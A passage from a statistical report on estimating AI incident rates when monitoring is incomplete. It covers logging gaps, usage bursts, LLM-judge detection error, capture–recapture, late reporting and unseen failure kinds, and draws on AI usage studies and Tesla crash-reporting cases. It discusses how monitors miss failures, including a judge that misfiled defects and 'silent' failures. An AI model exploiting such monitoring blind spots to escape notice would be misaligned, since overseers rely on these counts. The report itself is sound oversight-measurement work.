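An outage at a random time does not bias the estimate, even when there is a burst. If the company is equally likely to lose any of the year's 26 fortnights, then in 25 cases out of 26 it loses an ordinary one, finds 88 incidents in the other 50 weeks and estimates 91.5 for the year. In the remaining case it loses the fortnight with the burst and estimates 52. The average of these estimates is exactly 90. But a company has only one year to report, and its estimate will be either slightly too high or far too low. If launches overload the logging system, the outage is no longer random and the low estimate becomes likely.

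### How regular is AI use?

Chatbot use follows fairly regular daily and weekly cycles. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10.31 million requests to OpenAI models that passed through one regional provider on Microsoft's Azure cloud over 213 days. Chat use was higher during working hours and on weekdays than at night and at weekends. Requests through the API, which are often automated, came in dense, irregular batches without this pattern.

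More recent data from business customers show both bursts and repeating cycles. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to models on Alibaba's cloud. Use peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning. But requests to the largest general-purpose model arrived in bursts on Monday and Tuesday and much more steadily on Thursday and Friday of the same week.

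For one of the smaller models, the irregularity was traceable to individual customers. Over 48 hours, 29 of its 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and a burst on Tuesday night coincided with a peak from a single client. This affects the risk error because, when one client dominates a burst, the incident rate during the burst is largely that of the client's application, which may be much safer or much more dangerous than the average.

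Agent use still follows a daily cycle. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks of activity on a large platform for general-purpose agents. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. Tasks started by people followed the working day, while those started automatically, 35.8% of the total, were spread more evenly. Many of the automatic tasks also repeated at short intervals. Groups of tasks that typically recurred within 30 minutes made up 88.3% of all recurring ones.

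A night-time gap on such a platform would cause a larger error than the one in the cosine example. If day and night are equally long and every request is equally risky, extrapolating from daytime monitoring alone overstates the weekday total by 70%. A count of night-time requests would remove this error. But if requests were twice as risky at night, for instance because nobody is awake to stop a runaway agent, scaling by the number of requests would make the total 13% too low. If automatic tasks become more common, night-time use will also grow, making a correction based on last year's cycle out of date.

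A platform with customers around the world may have no pronounced daily cycle. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found none in the volume of 1.48 billion requests to a global marketplace for AI models over four months. Requests still clustered at the scale of seconds. Even in the least bursty group of models, the busiest 5% of seconds carried nearly 9.5% of the traffic. A monitoring gap of a few seconds therefore misses more requests at some moments than at others, although the differences average out over a year unless the traffic peaks cause the gaps.

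Students' use of AI assistants can peak at different times of day. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) reports that use of Syntea, a study assistant, was highest around 11:00 and on Tuesdays, and lowest on Sundays. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports that use of a computer-science assistant stayed high from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. Its use also rose before exams and fell during the autumn break. An analyst who used Syntea's daily cycle to fill gaps in the computer-science assistant's logs would underestimate late-evening use.

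What people use AI for also varies by time of day, day of the week and time of year. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. On desktop computers, work and careers became the leading topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends. Conversations about relationships spiked on Valentine's Day, and some school subjects declined in the summer. If an incident is harmful advice about a relationship, for example, its rate per conversation will vary with the topics. Even an exact count of the conversations in a monitoring gap therefore leaves an error in the estimated number of incidents.

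Some changes in the Copilot data did not repeat. Creating art and designs ranked third and fourth on desktop for two months and then dropped out of the top ten, which the researchers tentatively connect with a wave of public interest in image generation. Programming was much more common in January than in September. Nine months of data cannot show whether such a change is part of a yearly cycle, and most AI products have no second comparable year of data.

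Use can also rise and fall over months. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents from popular public code repositories on GitHub. Apart from one unusual fortnight, sessions rose to about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 a day by September. Late reporting could cause a similar decline in incident counts, but not in session counts. If a company with this pattern of use lost its April logs and estimated the year's total from September's, it would badly underestimate its use.

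There is less evidence on launches. Zhang and colleagues give model releases as an example of what can suddenly redirect traffic, but they don't measure the resulting surge. A fortnight with ten times the usual traffic is therefore an illustration, not a typical figure. There is some evidence that a burst can raise the number of failures per request. When Wang and colleagues replayed their recorded traffic on a test server, changes in how tightly requests were bunched together filled the server's memory and caused spikes in failed requests. These requests got no answer at all, so they matter for a reliability estimate but provide little evidence about harmful answers.

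Use of many AI products follows daily, weekly and school-year cycles, with irregular bursts. An analyst can use the cycles to fill short, scattered gaps, but for a gap of several days, it is safer to assume that the missing period might have been unusual until a separate count of use shows otherwise.

### Counting use separately from incidents

The easiest way to protect against a gap in time is to count use hourly in a system that keeps working when the logging fails. The count should be separated by product and model version. It should also separate tasks that people started from tasks that started automatically, because their daily patterns differ.

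The choice between counting sessions and counting requests matters more in a burst than in ordinary weeks. On the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, half of all sessions contained at most two requests, but the largest 5% of sessions produced 56.1% of the requests. If a logging system drops only those largest sessions, the company could lose records of 5% of its sessions but more than half of the requests in which something could have gone wrong.

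Even a complete count can show a burst in use that didn't happen. The unusual fortnight in the GitHub data, from 24 November to 8 December 2025, contained 54,299 sessions. Of these, 35,080 were requests for a code review, a type that was rare at all other times. Richards and colleagues suggest that GitHub briefly recorded review requests as agent sessions. Without them, the fortnight had about 1,300 sessions a day instead of 3,600. Anyone dividing incidents by sessions would have seen the incident rate fall by almost two-thirds with no change in how the agents behaved, provided the review requests caused no incidents. A sudden jump in use is more believable if it also appears in a source that a change of logging format can't affect, such as computing costs.

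Sampling a fixed number of conversations per day or week leaves a less obvious gap, because the sample covers a smaller share of use in busy periods. Costa-Gomes and colleagues sampled about 144,000 conversations every day, regardless of the total, which is a sensible way to compare topics. But suppose the company with the launch fortnight reviewed the same number of conversations every week and pooled the results. Its pooled rate would be (50 × 1 + 2 × 2)/52 = 1.04 incidents per unit of use. Over 70 units, that gives an estimate of 73 incidents instead of 90, even though no week is missing from the records. The company can correct the error by weighting each week's rate by that week's use, which gives 50 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 90.

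Some data sets cover only the busiest hours. *SMetric* (2026) uses recordings from two computer clusters serving a commercial coding agent, made between 10:00 and 12:00 on 29 May 2026. The researchers chose peak hours to study the system under load, and two hours are enough for that. But scaling those two hours up to a year would repeat the error in the cosine example, and the data include no other day or night for comparison.

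A company that can't afford full logging all year can still get a good estimate by choosing carefully which weeks to log. Suppose it logs the launch fortnight and ten randomly chosen ordinary weeks. It would find 40 incidents in the fortnight and about 10 in the other ten weeks, which scale up to 50 for all the ordinary weeks. The annual estimate is again 90, with a standard error of about 14 if ordinary incidents are independent. This company monitored for only 23% of the year, yet its estimate is much better than the 52 from the company that monitored for 96%.

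### Clustered incidents and the width of the range

Bursts also affect the uncertainty of estimates from complete logs, because related incidents cause overdispersion. An analyst can measure it by comparing each week's count y with the count μ that a model predicts for that week's use:

φ = [sum over weeks of (y − μ)²/μ] / (number of weeks − number of fitted parameters)

If incidents are independent and the model is right, φ is close to 1. Otherwise the analyst multiplies each variance by φ and each standard error by √φ. For the invented service with the consumer app and the agents, the stratified estimate was 80 incidents with a standard error of 12.8. If φ were 4, the standard error would double to 25.6, and the 95% range would widen from 55–105 to 30–130. The lower end would then be no higher than the number of incidents the company has already confirmed.

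Some trends remain after the correction. In the California self-driving data, Pan and colleagues found that disengagements per mile still fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% a month for Pony AI after they widened the standard errors. They warn that multiplying the standard errors by √φ rescales the variance without explaining it. The extra variation could come from unusual months, changes in the fleet or different routes, each of which would call for a different model.

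One alternative is the *negative binomial* distribution, which Zhang and colleagues use for the number of requests in a short interval. Its variance is μ + μ²/θ, where a smaller θ means more clustering. The variance grows faster than the mean, so busy weeks are relatively less predictable than with a constant φ. A few dozen incidents are rarely enough to tell which model is better.

Looking at the causes of the incidents is often more informative. An *episode* is a group of incidents with a common cause, such as one faulty update. If episodes are independent, φ is roughly the sum of s² divided by the sum of s, where s is the number of incidents in each episode. Episodes of four incidents each would give φ = 4, however many episodes there were. But if nine of 30 incidents were isolated and the other 21 came from one faulty update, φ would be (9 + 441)/30 = 15. Those 30 incidents would then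 give about as precise an estimate of the long-run rate as two independent incidents.

The analyst can turn this into a range by bootstrapping, as long as each draw keeps whole episodes together. Assuming the company recorded every incident in the year with 90, the analyst divides that year into 26 fortnights, with 40 incidents in the launch fortnight and two in each of the others. The analyst then draws 26 fortnights at random, allowing repeats, and adds up their incidents. The launch fortnight is absent from about 36% of these artificial years, giving 52 incidents. It appears once in about 38%, giving 90, and more often in the rest. The middle 95% of the totals runs from 52 to 166.

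The annual count in this example is exactly 90, since the company recorded everything. The range of 52 to 166 applies to the expected number in a year of this kind, and it is wide because the company has seen only one launch. Drawing single weeks instead of fortnights would treat the two launch weeks as unrelated and reduce the upper end from 166 to 147. A Poisson range around 90 would be about 71 to 109.

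Even this range is rough, because resampling can repeat the one launch in the data but can't produce a worse one. If the company launches exactly once a year, it should also keep the launch fortnight in every artificial year and resample launches and ordinary weeks separately. It would then need data from several launches to know how much they vary.

None of these corrections can make up for a burst that is missing from the data. A model with a constant weekly rate gives φ = 7.9 when the launch fortnight is included. The company that lost the fortnight would see no sign of overdispersion in its recorded weeks and would calculate a narrow range around 52.

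### Scenarios for a missing fortnight

When a burst may have fallen into a gap, the company has to state its assumptions about the gap. Let u be use in the missing fortnight divided by use in an ordinary fortnight, and let k again be the rate ratio, here the incident rate during the gap divided by the recorded rate. The estimated annual count is 50 + 2 × u × k.

| Assumption about the missing fortnight | u | k | Annual count |
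|---|---|---|---|
| The service was down as well as the logging | 0 | – | 50 |
| An ordinary fortnight | 1 | 1 | 52 |
| A faulty update without extra use | 1 | 10 | 70 |
| A launch with the usual risk | 10 | 1 | 70 |
| A launch with double the risk | 10 | 2 | 90 |
| A launch with a serious new fault | 10 | 5 | 150 |

A count of use during the missing fortnight fixes u and rules out most of the rows. If use was ten times the usual level, the formula becomes 50 + 20k, and the company would exceed a limit of 100 incidents a year if k were above 2.5. If use was ordinary, k would have to be above 25. With the count, we can therefore calculate how high k would have to be to change the conclusion, though not k itself.

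The best evidence for k is usually other launches that the company recorded. Suppose that in three earlier launches the incident rate was 1.2, 1.5 and 3 times the ordinary rate. Applying these ratios to the missing fortnight gives estimated totals of 74, 80 and 110 incidents. The launches serve the same purpose as the ten watched nights in the daily cycle, but they are much weaker evidence because each involves a different model, often with new tools and new users, whereas nights are much alike. The company should publish all three results, along with a scenario worse than any of them if the new model could do things that earlier ones could not.

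The company should also check whether anything else happened during the gap, using records kept outside the telemetry, such as release notes, logs of safety filter changes and the dates of large customers' contracts. If nothing changed that week and use was normal, it probably needs only one scenario, an ordinary week. It needs several scenarios when the gap begins an hour after an update, because the update may have caused both the gap and the incidents.

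## Incidents missed or reported late within monitored use

A company can miss an incident even in use that it monitors. The use still counts as exposure but the incident is not counted, so the estimated rate is too low. Tesla's crash data are a well-documented example. After a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (April 2024) concluded that gaps in the data Tesla receives from its cars left the true Autopilot crash rate uncertain. The missing data were crashes, rather than mostly miles as in the Autosteer dispute.

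A Tesla can report a crash only if it has an adequate cellular connection and its antenna survives the crash. Even then, Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that deploy an airbag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. In the United States, only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 included an airbag deployment. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that the cars never reported to Tesla.

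How much the minor crashes matter depends on the definition of an incident. Tesla usually publishes the number of miles driven per deployment of these devices, and under that definition a crash without a deployment isn't an incident. The damaged antennas are a bigger problem because they can keep severe crashes that meet the definition out of the count. An analyst can't divide Tesla's count by 0.18 to estimate all its police-reported crashes, since the 18% covers every make of car and Autopilot crashes may be more or less severe than average.

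Better monitoring can make a product look worse by revealing more incidents. Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so NHTSA did not compare Tesla with them by the number of reports alone.

In a letter published in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims for Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs a supervising driver (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They object that Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if it was active within five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. Tesla's published figures therefore leave out a crash that happens ten seconds after the driver takes control. The letter is advocacy and relies heavily on a Reuters investigation, but it also cites Tesla's own safety report, in which the company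 acknowledges that poor connectivity or damaged communication systems can prevent it from capturing some events.

NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in glare and other poor visibility. In March 2026, the agency wrote that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, and that this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. According to Transport Topics, the agency had by then identified nine crashes, up from four when the investigation began in 2024. By July, NHTSA (2026) had upgraded the investigation and was asking Tesla for more information.

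### Correcting for detection errors

AI services have a similar problem, because nobody can read millions of conversations. Software, often another language model acting as a judge, flags the suspicious ones. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of true incidents that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. If θ is the true share of conversations with an incident, the flagged share p is

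p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the incidents that the software catches and the other is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a service flags 0.2% of its conversations for a fairly common kind of failure, and its software has a sensitivity of 80%. The estimate then depends heavily on the specificity:

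| Specificity | False alarms per million harmless conversations | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.250% |
| 99.95% | 500 | 0.188% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.125% |
| 99.8% | 2,000 | 0 |
| 99.7% | 3,000 | −0.125% |

Raising specificity from 99.9% to 99.95% increases the estimate by about half. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99.9%, raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% lowers the estimate only from 0.143% to 0.111%.

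The negative share in the last row means that false alarms alone would produce more flags than the service recorded, so the assumed specificity must be too low, unless the shortage of flags is due to chance. Researchers get negative estimates in practice when they have too few checked examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity rested on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. Its classifier, which looks for similar comments in peer reviews, left 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs unflagged, so the correction works only if the classifier flags at least 3.2% of pairs. If it flagged only 0.2%, the correction would be useless because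 the estimate would always be set to zero.

### How many conversations people have to check

Companies estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, which is a collection of conversations that both the software and human reviewers have classified. The set is finite, so its errors carry over into the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance:

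Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of conversations the software screened, m₀ is the number of harmless conversations in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of incidents in it. In simulations, 95% intervals based on this formula (with a small adjustment) contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals computed from the raw flagged share almost never did.

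For the service above, with specificity at 99.9% and n in the millions, a calibration set with 1,000 harmless conversations gives a margin of about ±0.25 percentage points, twice the estimate. With 10,000 harmless conversations, the margin is ±0.08 points, for a range of roughly 0.05% to 0.20%. Uncertainty about sensitivity adds little to the margin, even if the set contains only 100 incidents.

Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 also makes the estimate unstable when the software is hardly better than guessing (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Small calibration sets are a problem even for common outcomes. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 checked examples for each of two experimental conditions, and its interval for the corrected difference between them ran from −15 to +20 percentage points.

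The 100 incidents in the calibration set can't come from the software's own flags. If reviewers check only flagged conversations, they know only about incidents the software caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. A company could instead use incidents found through random checks or complaints, or plant artificial incidents in test traffic, although these may be easier to recognise than real ones.

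### When the software flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. They compared its automatic quality check with human review of 100 deliberately difficult simulated conversations. The check marked none of the conversations as failed, while the human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. Because p, the share of conversations the check marked as failed, is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity.

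The judge had often recorded the problems, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about faulty carts or order confirmations under brand voice. The final check did not use these scores, because the company had set it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not answer or broke a fixed rule.

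Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that a rate of zero from such a check can't set an upper limit on the true rate without human data. That is right for this check, whose sensitivity was close to zero. If they had known that it caught 80% of defective conversations, finding none in 100 would have been fairly good evidence that the true rate was below about 4%, by the rule of three. The evidence comes from one product, and the 23 defects rest on one analyst's review, so the exact figures probably don't apply elsewhere. Still, the case gives companies a reason to test the whole path from an event to the published count, because testing only whether the model recognises the event would have missed the problem here.

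### Combining human checks with software flags

If reviewers check a random sample of this year's conversations, the company doesn't have to estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. *Prediction-powered inference* applies the software to every conversation and uses the sample to correct its average error:

estimate = flagged share of all conversations + (incident share in the sample − flagged share in the sample)

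Suppose the software flags 0.2% of all conversations. In a random sample of 100,000, it flags 210 conversations and human reviewers find 130 incidents. The combined estimate is 0.2% + (0.13% − 0.21%) = 0.12%, compared with 0.13% from human review alone. The combined estimate is lower because the sample had a slightly higher share of flagged conversations than the full set, and so probably a slightly higher share of incidents.

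With software this error-prone, the basic formula is no more precise than using the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the software a weight w:

estimate = incident share in the sample + w × (flagged share of all conversations − flagged share in the sample)

In this example the best weight is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.125% with a 95% margin of about ±0.017 percentage points. With the same 100,000 labels, the margin is ±0.022 for human labels alone and ±0.027 for Rogan–Gladen. The weighted estimate would need only about 60,000 labels to match the precision of 100,000 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues also found that correcting a judge can be less precise than not using one. They tested seven judges on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to give a more precise estimate than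 the same number of human labels alone.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labels are old or come from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues simulated a calibration set in which the true share of positives differed from that in the data of interest. Prediction-powered inference was biased, but Rogan–Gladen was not, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. With real incidents, they may change. If a new model makes subtler mistakes than the old one, the judge will miss more of them, and a correction that uses last year's sensitivity will give too low a rate. Labeling a fresh random sample is safer if the company can afford it.

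A company can save more labour by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose the service has 10 million conversations, of which 20,000 are flagged. Reviewers check 2,000 flagged conversations and confirm incidents in half of them, which implies 10,000 incidents among all the flagged conversations. They also check 20,000 unflagged conversations and find five incidents, which implies that the software missed about 2,500. The estimated total is 12,500 incidents, or 0.125% of conversations, from 22,000 labels. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five missed incidents, because an observed count of five is compatible with an expected number from 1.6 to 11.7. The total could therefore range from about 10,800 to 15,800.

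None of this works for the invented company with the consumer app and the agents, which has one known incident per 2 million recorded conversations. Software with 99.9% specificity would raise 60,000 false alarms in the company's 60 million recorded conversations. Reviewers could remove these in 1,000 hours, at a minute each. But a sample of 20,000 unflagged conversations would almost certainly contain no incident, even if the software had missed half of all incidents, so the company needs another source of evidence about what it missed.

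### Estimating missed incidents from two sources

Suppose the 30 known incidents came from two sources. Automatic monitoring, with human confirmation, found 24. Users reported 15, of which monitoring also found nine, or 60%. If monitoring also found 60% of the incidents that users did not report, the estimated total is 24/0.6 = 40.

Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. For small numbers the plain calculation tends to be too high, so analysts commonly use Chapman's version. With n₁ incidents from one source, n₂ from the other and m in both, it is

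N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 25 × 16/10 − 1 = 39

The company knows of 30 incidents in its recorded use and has probably missed about nine more, for a total of about 39. The standard error is 5.7, which gives a 95% range of about 28 to 50 for the total. Because 30 incidents are already known, the range becomes 30 to 50.

The missed incidents also raise the estimate for the whole service. If the same proportion of incidents was missed in both products, the stratified estimate of 80 a year would become 80 × 39/30 = 104. It would be 90 if all nine missed incidents occurred in the consumer app and 110 if all nine occurred in the agent service. The agent service gives the higher figure because each incident recorded there represents more unrecorded use.

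Capture–recapture assumes that an incident's chance of appearing in one source has nothing to do with its chance of appearing in the other. That is unlikely for AI incidents. An agent that deletes a customer's database will probably set off an alarm and provoke a complaint, whereas a subtly wrong figure in a report may do neither. The following 60 incidents would produce exactly the company's data:

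| | True incidents | Found by monitoring | Reported by users | In both sources | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Subtle | 40 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| All | 60 | 24 | 15 | 9 | 30 |

Within each row, the two sources are independent. But most of the incidents recorded by both sources are conspicuous, so monitoring seems to catch 60% of all incidents when it catches 40%. The estimate is 39 incidents, far below the true count of 60, which lies outside the 95% range of 30 to 50.

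The company could apply Chapman's formula to each row separately if it can tell conspicuous incidents from subtle ones. This gives about 20 conspicuous and 26 subtle incidents. The total of 46 is closer, but the figure for subtle incidents depends on a single incident that appears in both sources. Adding a third source, such as customers' own audits, lets the analyst test whether two of the sources tend to include the same incidents, but incidents too subtle for all three would still be missed.

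Two people independently checked the same 80 conversations from the ordering agent for defects. One flagged 15 and the other flagged nine, with eight in common. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of about 17 defective conversations, one more than the 16 they flagged between them. Because both people read the same transcripts with the same instructions, they were likely to overlook the same defects, so 17 is better read as a minimum.

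Some errors make the estimate too high instead. If monitoring stops an incident before the user notices anything, the user won't report it, and the overlap shrinks. Poor matching has the same effect. If the company fails to recognise that two of the user reports describe incidents already in its logs, it counts seven shared incidents and 32 known ones, and Chapman's formula gives 49 instead of 39. Account numbers and times can help with matching, but a user who complains weeks later may not remember either.

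### Correcting for late reports

Some incidents are missing only because nobody has reported them yet. Suppose that at the end of the year, a different service counts the incidents that occurred in each quarter. In earlier years, 30% of incidents were on record by the end of the quarter in which they occurred, 70% one quarter later, 90% two quarters later and all of them three quarters later.

| Quarter | Incidents reported so far | Share reported by now | Estimated total |
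|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| April–June | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| July–September | 14 | 70% | 20 |
| October–December | 6 | 30% | 20 |

The raw incident counts fell by 70% during the year, but the corrected counts show no decline. A company that launched a safety measure in July could easily credit it with a drop that came only from delayed reporting.

The corrected figure for the last quarter is also uncertain. Six reports are compatible with an expected number from 2.2 to 13.1, and dividing by 0.3 gives a range of 7 to 44. The real number of incidents could have halved or doubled, and the company has to wait for more reports to find out.

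The analyst should estimate each reporting share from quarters that are old enough for the slower reports to have arrived. Every known incident from October to December has a delay of less than three months, because incidents with longer delays have not reached the company yet. Including these recent incidents in the average delay makes reporting look faster than it is and the correction too small.

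The correction also fails if reporting speeds up or slows down. Suppose the company adds a report button in October, and 50% of incidents are now reported within the quarter. Six reports then represent 12 incidents, but dividing by the old 30% still gives 20 and hides a real improvement.

Tesla's crash reports show that reporting delays can be irregular. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025). The rules required most of these crashes to be reported within one or five days of Tesla learning of them. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others one by one. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In October, NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for information about its compliance.

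Counting these crashes by report date would have shown a false surge when the batch arrived. Counting them by crash date avoids that surge, but the earlier months would have looked safer than they were until the batch arrived. Reporting delays from before the fault would not have predicted the late batch. Companies should therefore record when each incident happened, when they learned of it, and when they reported it. The legal deadline runs from the date the company learns of the incident, so a company can meet a five-day deadline and still report a crash that happened months ago.

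Epidemiologists use *nowcasting* to estimate current cases from incomplete reports. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) described an attempt to apply it to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that his organisation maintains, and concluded that it is possible but "super hard". Correcting for delays in public reporting does not account for incidents that nobody publicises.

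### Incidents of a kind that nobody was looking for

All of these corrections assume that someone would recognise an incident on seeing it. In the ordering agent's case, people identified 30 recurring faults, 15 of which were in areas for which the automatic judge had no category, such as keeping track of the cart. Users may not recognise a new kind of failure either, and if neither they nor the judge do, capture–recapture can't estimate how many such incidents they missed.

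Monitoring may often miss failures in the uses it covers. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 publicly documented failures of deployed systems and classed 53% as silent, meaning that the monitoring in place could not distinguish them from normal operation. In one case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after travelling, and no part of the system checked its answers against the airline's policy. The sample is small and comes from court records and similar sources, so the 53% doesn't describe failures in general. It also excludes silent failures that nobody discovered.

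A company can estimate how often unfamiliar failures occur by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations and note every kind of problem they find. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next conversation contains a kind of failure absent from the sample. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations in the sample. If many kinds appeared only once, the sample probably missed many others by chance.

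Suppose reviewers read 10,000 agent conversations and find failures, mostly minor, in 400 of them. They sort these failures into 60 kinds, 25 of which occurred only once. The estimated missing mass, which is the share of conversations that would contain a kind of failure the reviewers have not seen, is 25/10,000, or roughly one in 400. Reviewers cannot tell from this estimate what those failures are or how many kinds there are.

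The result depends on how finely the reviewers divide the failures into kinds. If every failure counts as its own kind, all 400 are new and the missing mass is the whole 4% failure rate. If "agent error" is the only kind, the missing mass falls to zero after the first failure. The division should therefore serve a practical purpose. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* suggests calling a failure new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it.

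That study uses 5,001 real sessions of coding agents. A language model described the failures in these sessions, and a clustering program sorted them into 538 kinds. The chance that a session contained a new kind of failure started at around 15% and took thousands of sessions to drop below 10%. The study also provides an upper limit on the missing mass that stays valid even if testers recalculate it after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit does not stay valid when used this way, because repeated checking makes it more likely that the limit will be too low at some point by chance.

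Prediction-powered checks reduce the number of checked labels needed here too. In the study, showing that the missing mass was below 10% took an average of 896 checked labels instead of 3,045 when an automatic labeller handled the rest, but the procedure had to examine 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. The experiment used another language model's labels as the truth, so it doesn't show how well the automatic labeller would agree with people. The guarantee also requires every failure to have some chance of a proper check, including those in sessions that the automatic labeller marks as harmless.

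A kind of failure that has appeared once or twice may be nearly as hard to monitor as one that has never appeared. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to situations for which a system has fewer than some minimum number of examples. An AI company could use this approach to estimate how often its agents fail in ways its reviewers have seen fewer than, say, five times.

A company can also look for misbehaviour before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulate deployment of a new model, look for new kinds of misbehaviour in its answers and estimate how often misbehaviour will occur. These estimates were informative about later rates in production. The simulations can start from public chat data, so outside researchers can run them without access to a company's logs.

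A low missing-mass estimate, like a clean result from a small audit, provides very little information about rare disasters, because no sample of practical size can rule out a sufficiently rare failure. The estimates also give every failure the same weight, so an unseen failure that destroys a hospital's records counts no more than an unseen formatting error.

Some harms never appear as a separate event in any conversation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* tested an eight-part set of criteria for escalating incidents on ten real and constructed cases. Rules that judge each incident separately missed harms that build up gradually, such as psychological harm from long-term chatbot use. The study recommends monitoring such harms against a tolerance level, as financial regulators do for some risks. A chatbot company, for example, might follow a random sample of users for several months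 and act if the share whose condition worsens exceeds a preset limit. It would also need a comparison group, because some users would have got worse without the chatbot.

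## Combining the uncertainties into one published range

So far the invented company has corrected its estimate for one problem at a time. Weighting each product by its true share of use raised the estimate from 50 incidents a year to 80. Correcting only for missed incidents would have raised it from 50 to 65. Adding both increases to 50 would give 95, but applying both corrections together gives 104, because the company must assume that the 30 incidents added by the weighting are also an undercount.

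Correcting biases separately can leave most of the error in place. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, simulated 1,000 studies of breastfeeding and childhood asthma with several known biases built in. An analysis that ignored the biases missed the true effect by 53% on a log scale. Correcting a single bias still left the estimate off by about 50% at best, while correcting all of them jointly reduced the error to 5%.

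The ranges also need to be analyzed together. Epidemiologists do this with *probabilistic bias analysis*, in which they give each unknown quantity a probability distribution and recalculate the estimate thousands of times with values drawn from those distributions. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* used this method to correct COVID-19 case counts for incomplete testing and imperfect tests, which are problems much like unrecorded use and missed incidents.

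### The Monte Carlo procedure

Repeating a calculation with random draws is called a Monte Carlo simulation. For the invented service it goes like this:

1. Draw an incident rate for each product from the gamma distributions used earlier for imputation (shape 21 and rate 15 for the agents, shape 9 and rate 45 for the consumer app).
2. Draw the rate ratio k from a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 and a 95% range from 0.5 to 2.
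3. Multiply each product's unrecorded conversations by its drawn rate and by k. Draw the number of unseen incidents from a Poisson distribution with that mean.
4. Correct for missed detection. Draw the number of incidents missed in recorded use from a gamma distribution with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 5.7, the figures from Chapman's estimator. Then draw further missed incidents in unrecorded use, in the same proportion.
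5. Add the incidents from any gap in time, using a scenario for how much use the gap contained and how risky it was. (This service has no such gap.)
6. Add the 30 known incidents and save the total.
7. Repeat all of this 10,000 times and sort the totals. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% range.

One round might draw rates of 1.2 and 0.25 per million and a k of 1.5. The expected number of unseen incidents is then (35 × 1.2 + 5 × 0.25) × 1.5 = 65, and the Poisson draw is 68. The round also draws six missed incidents in recorded use, a fifth of the 30 known ones, so it adds about a fifth of 65, say 14, for unrecorded use. The total is 30 + 68 + 6 + 14 = 118.

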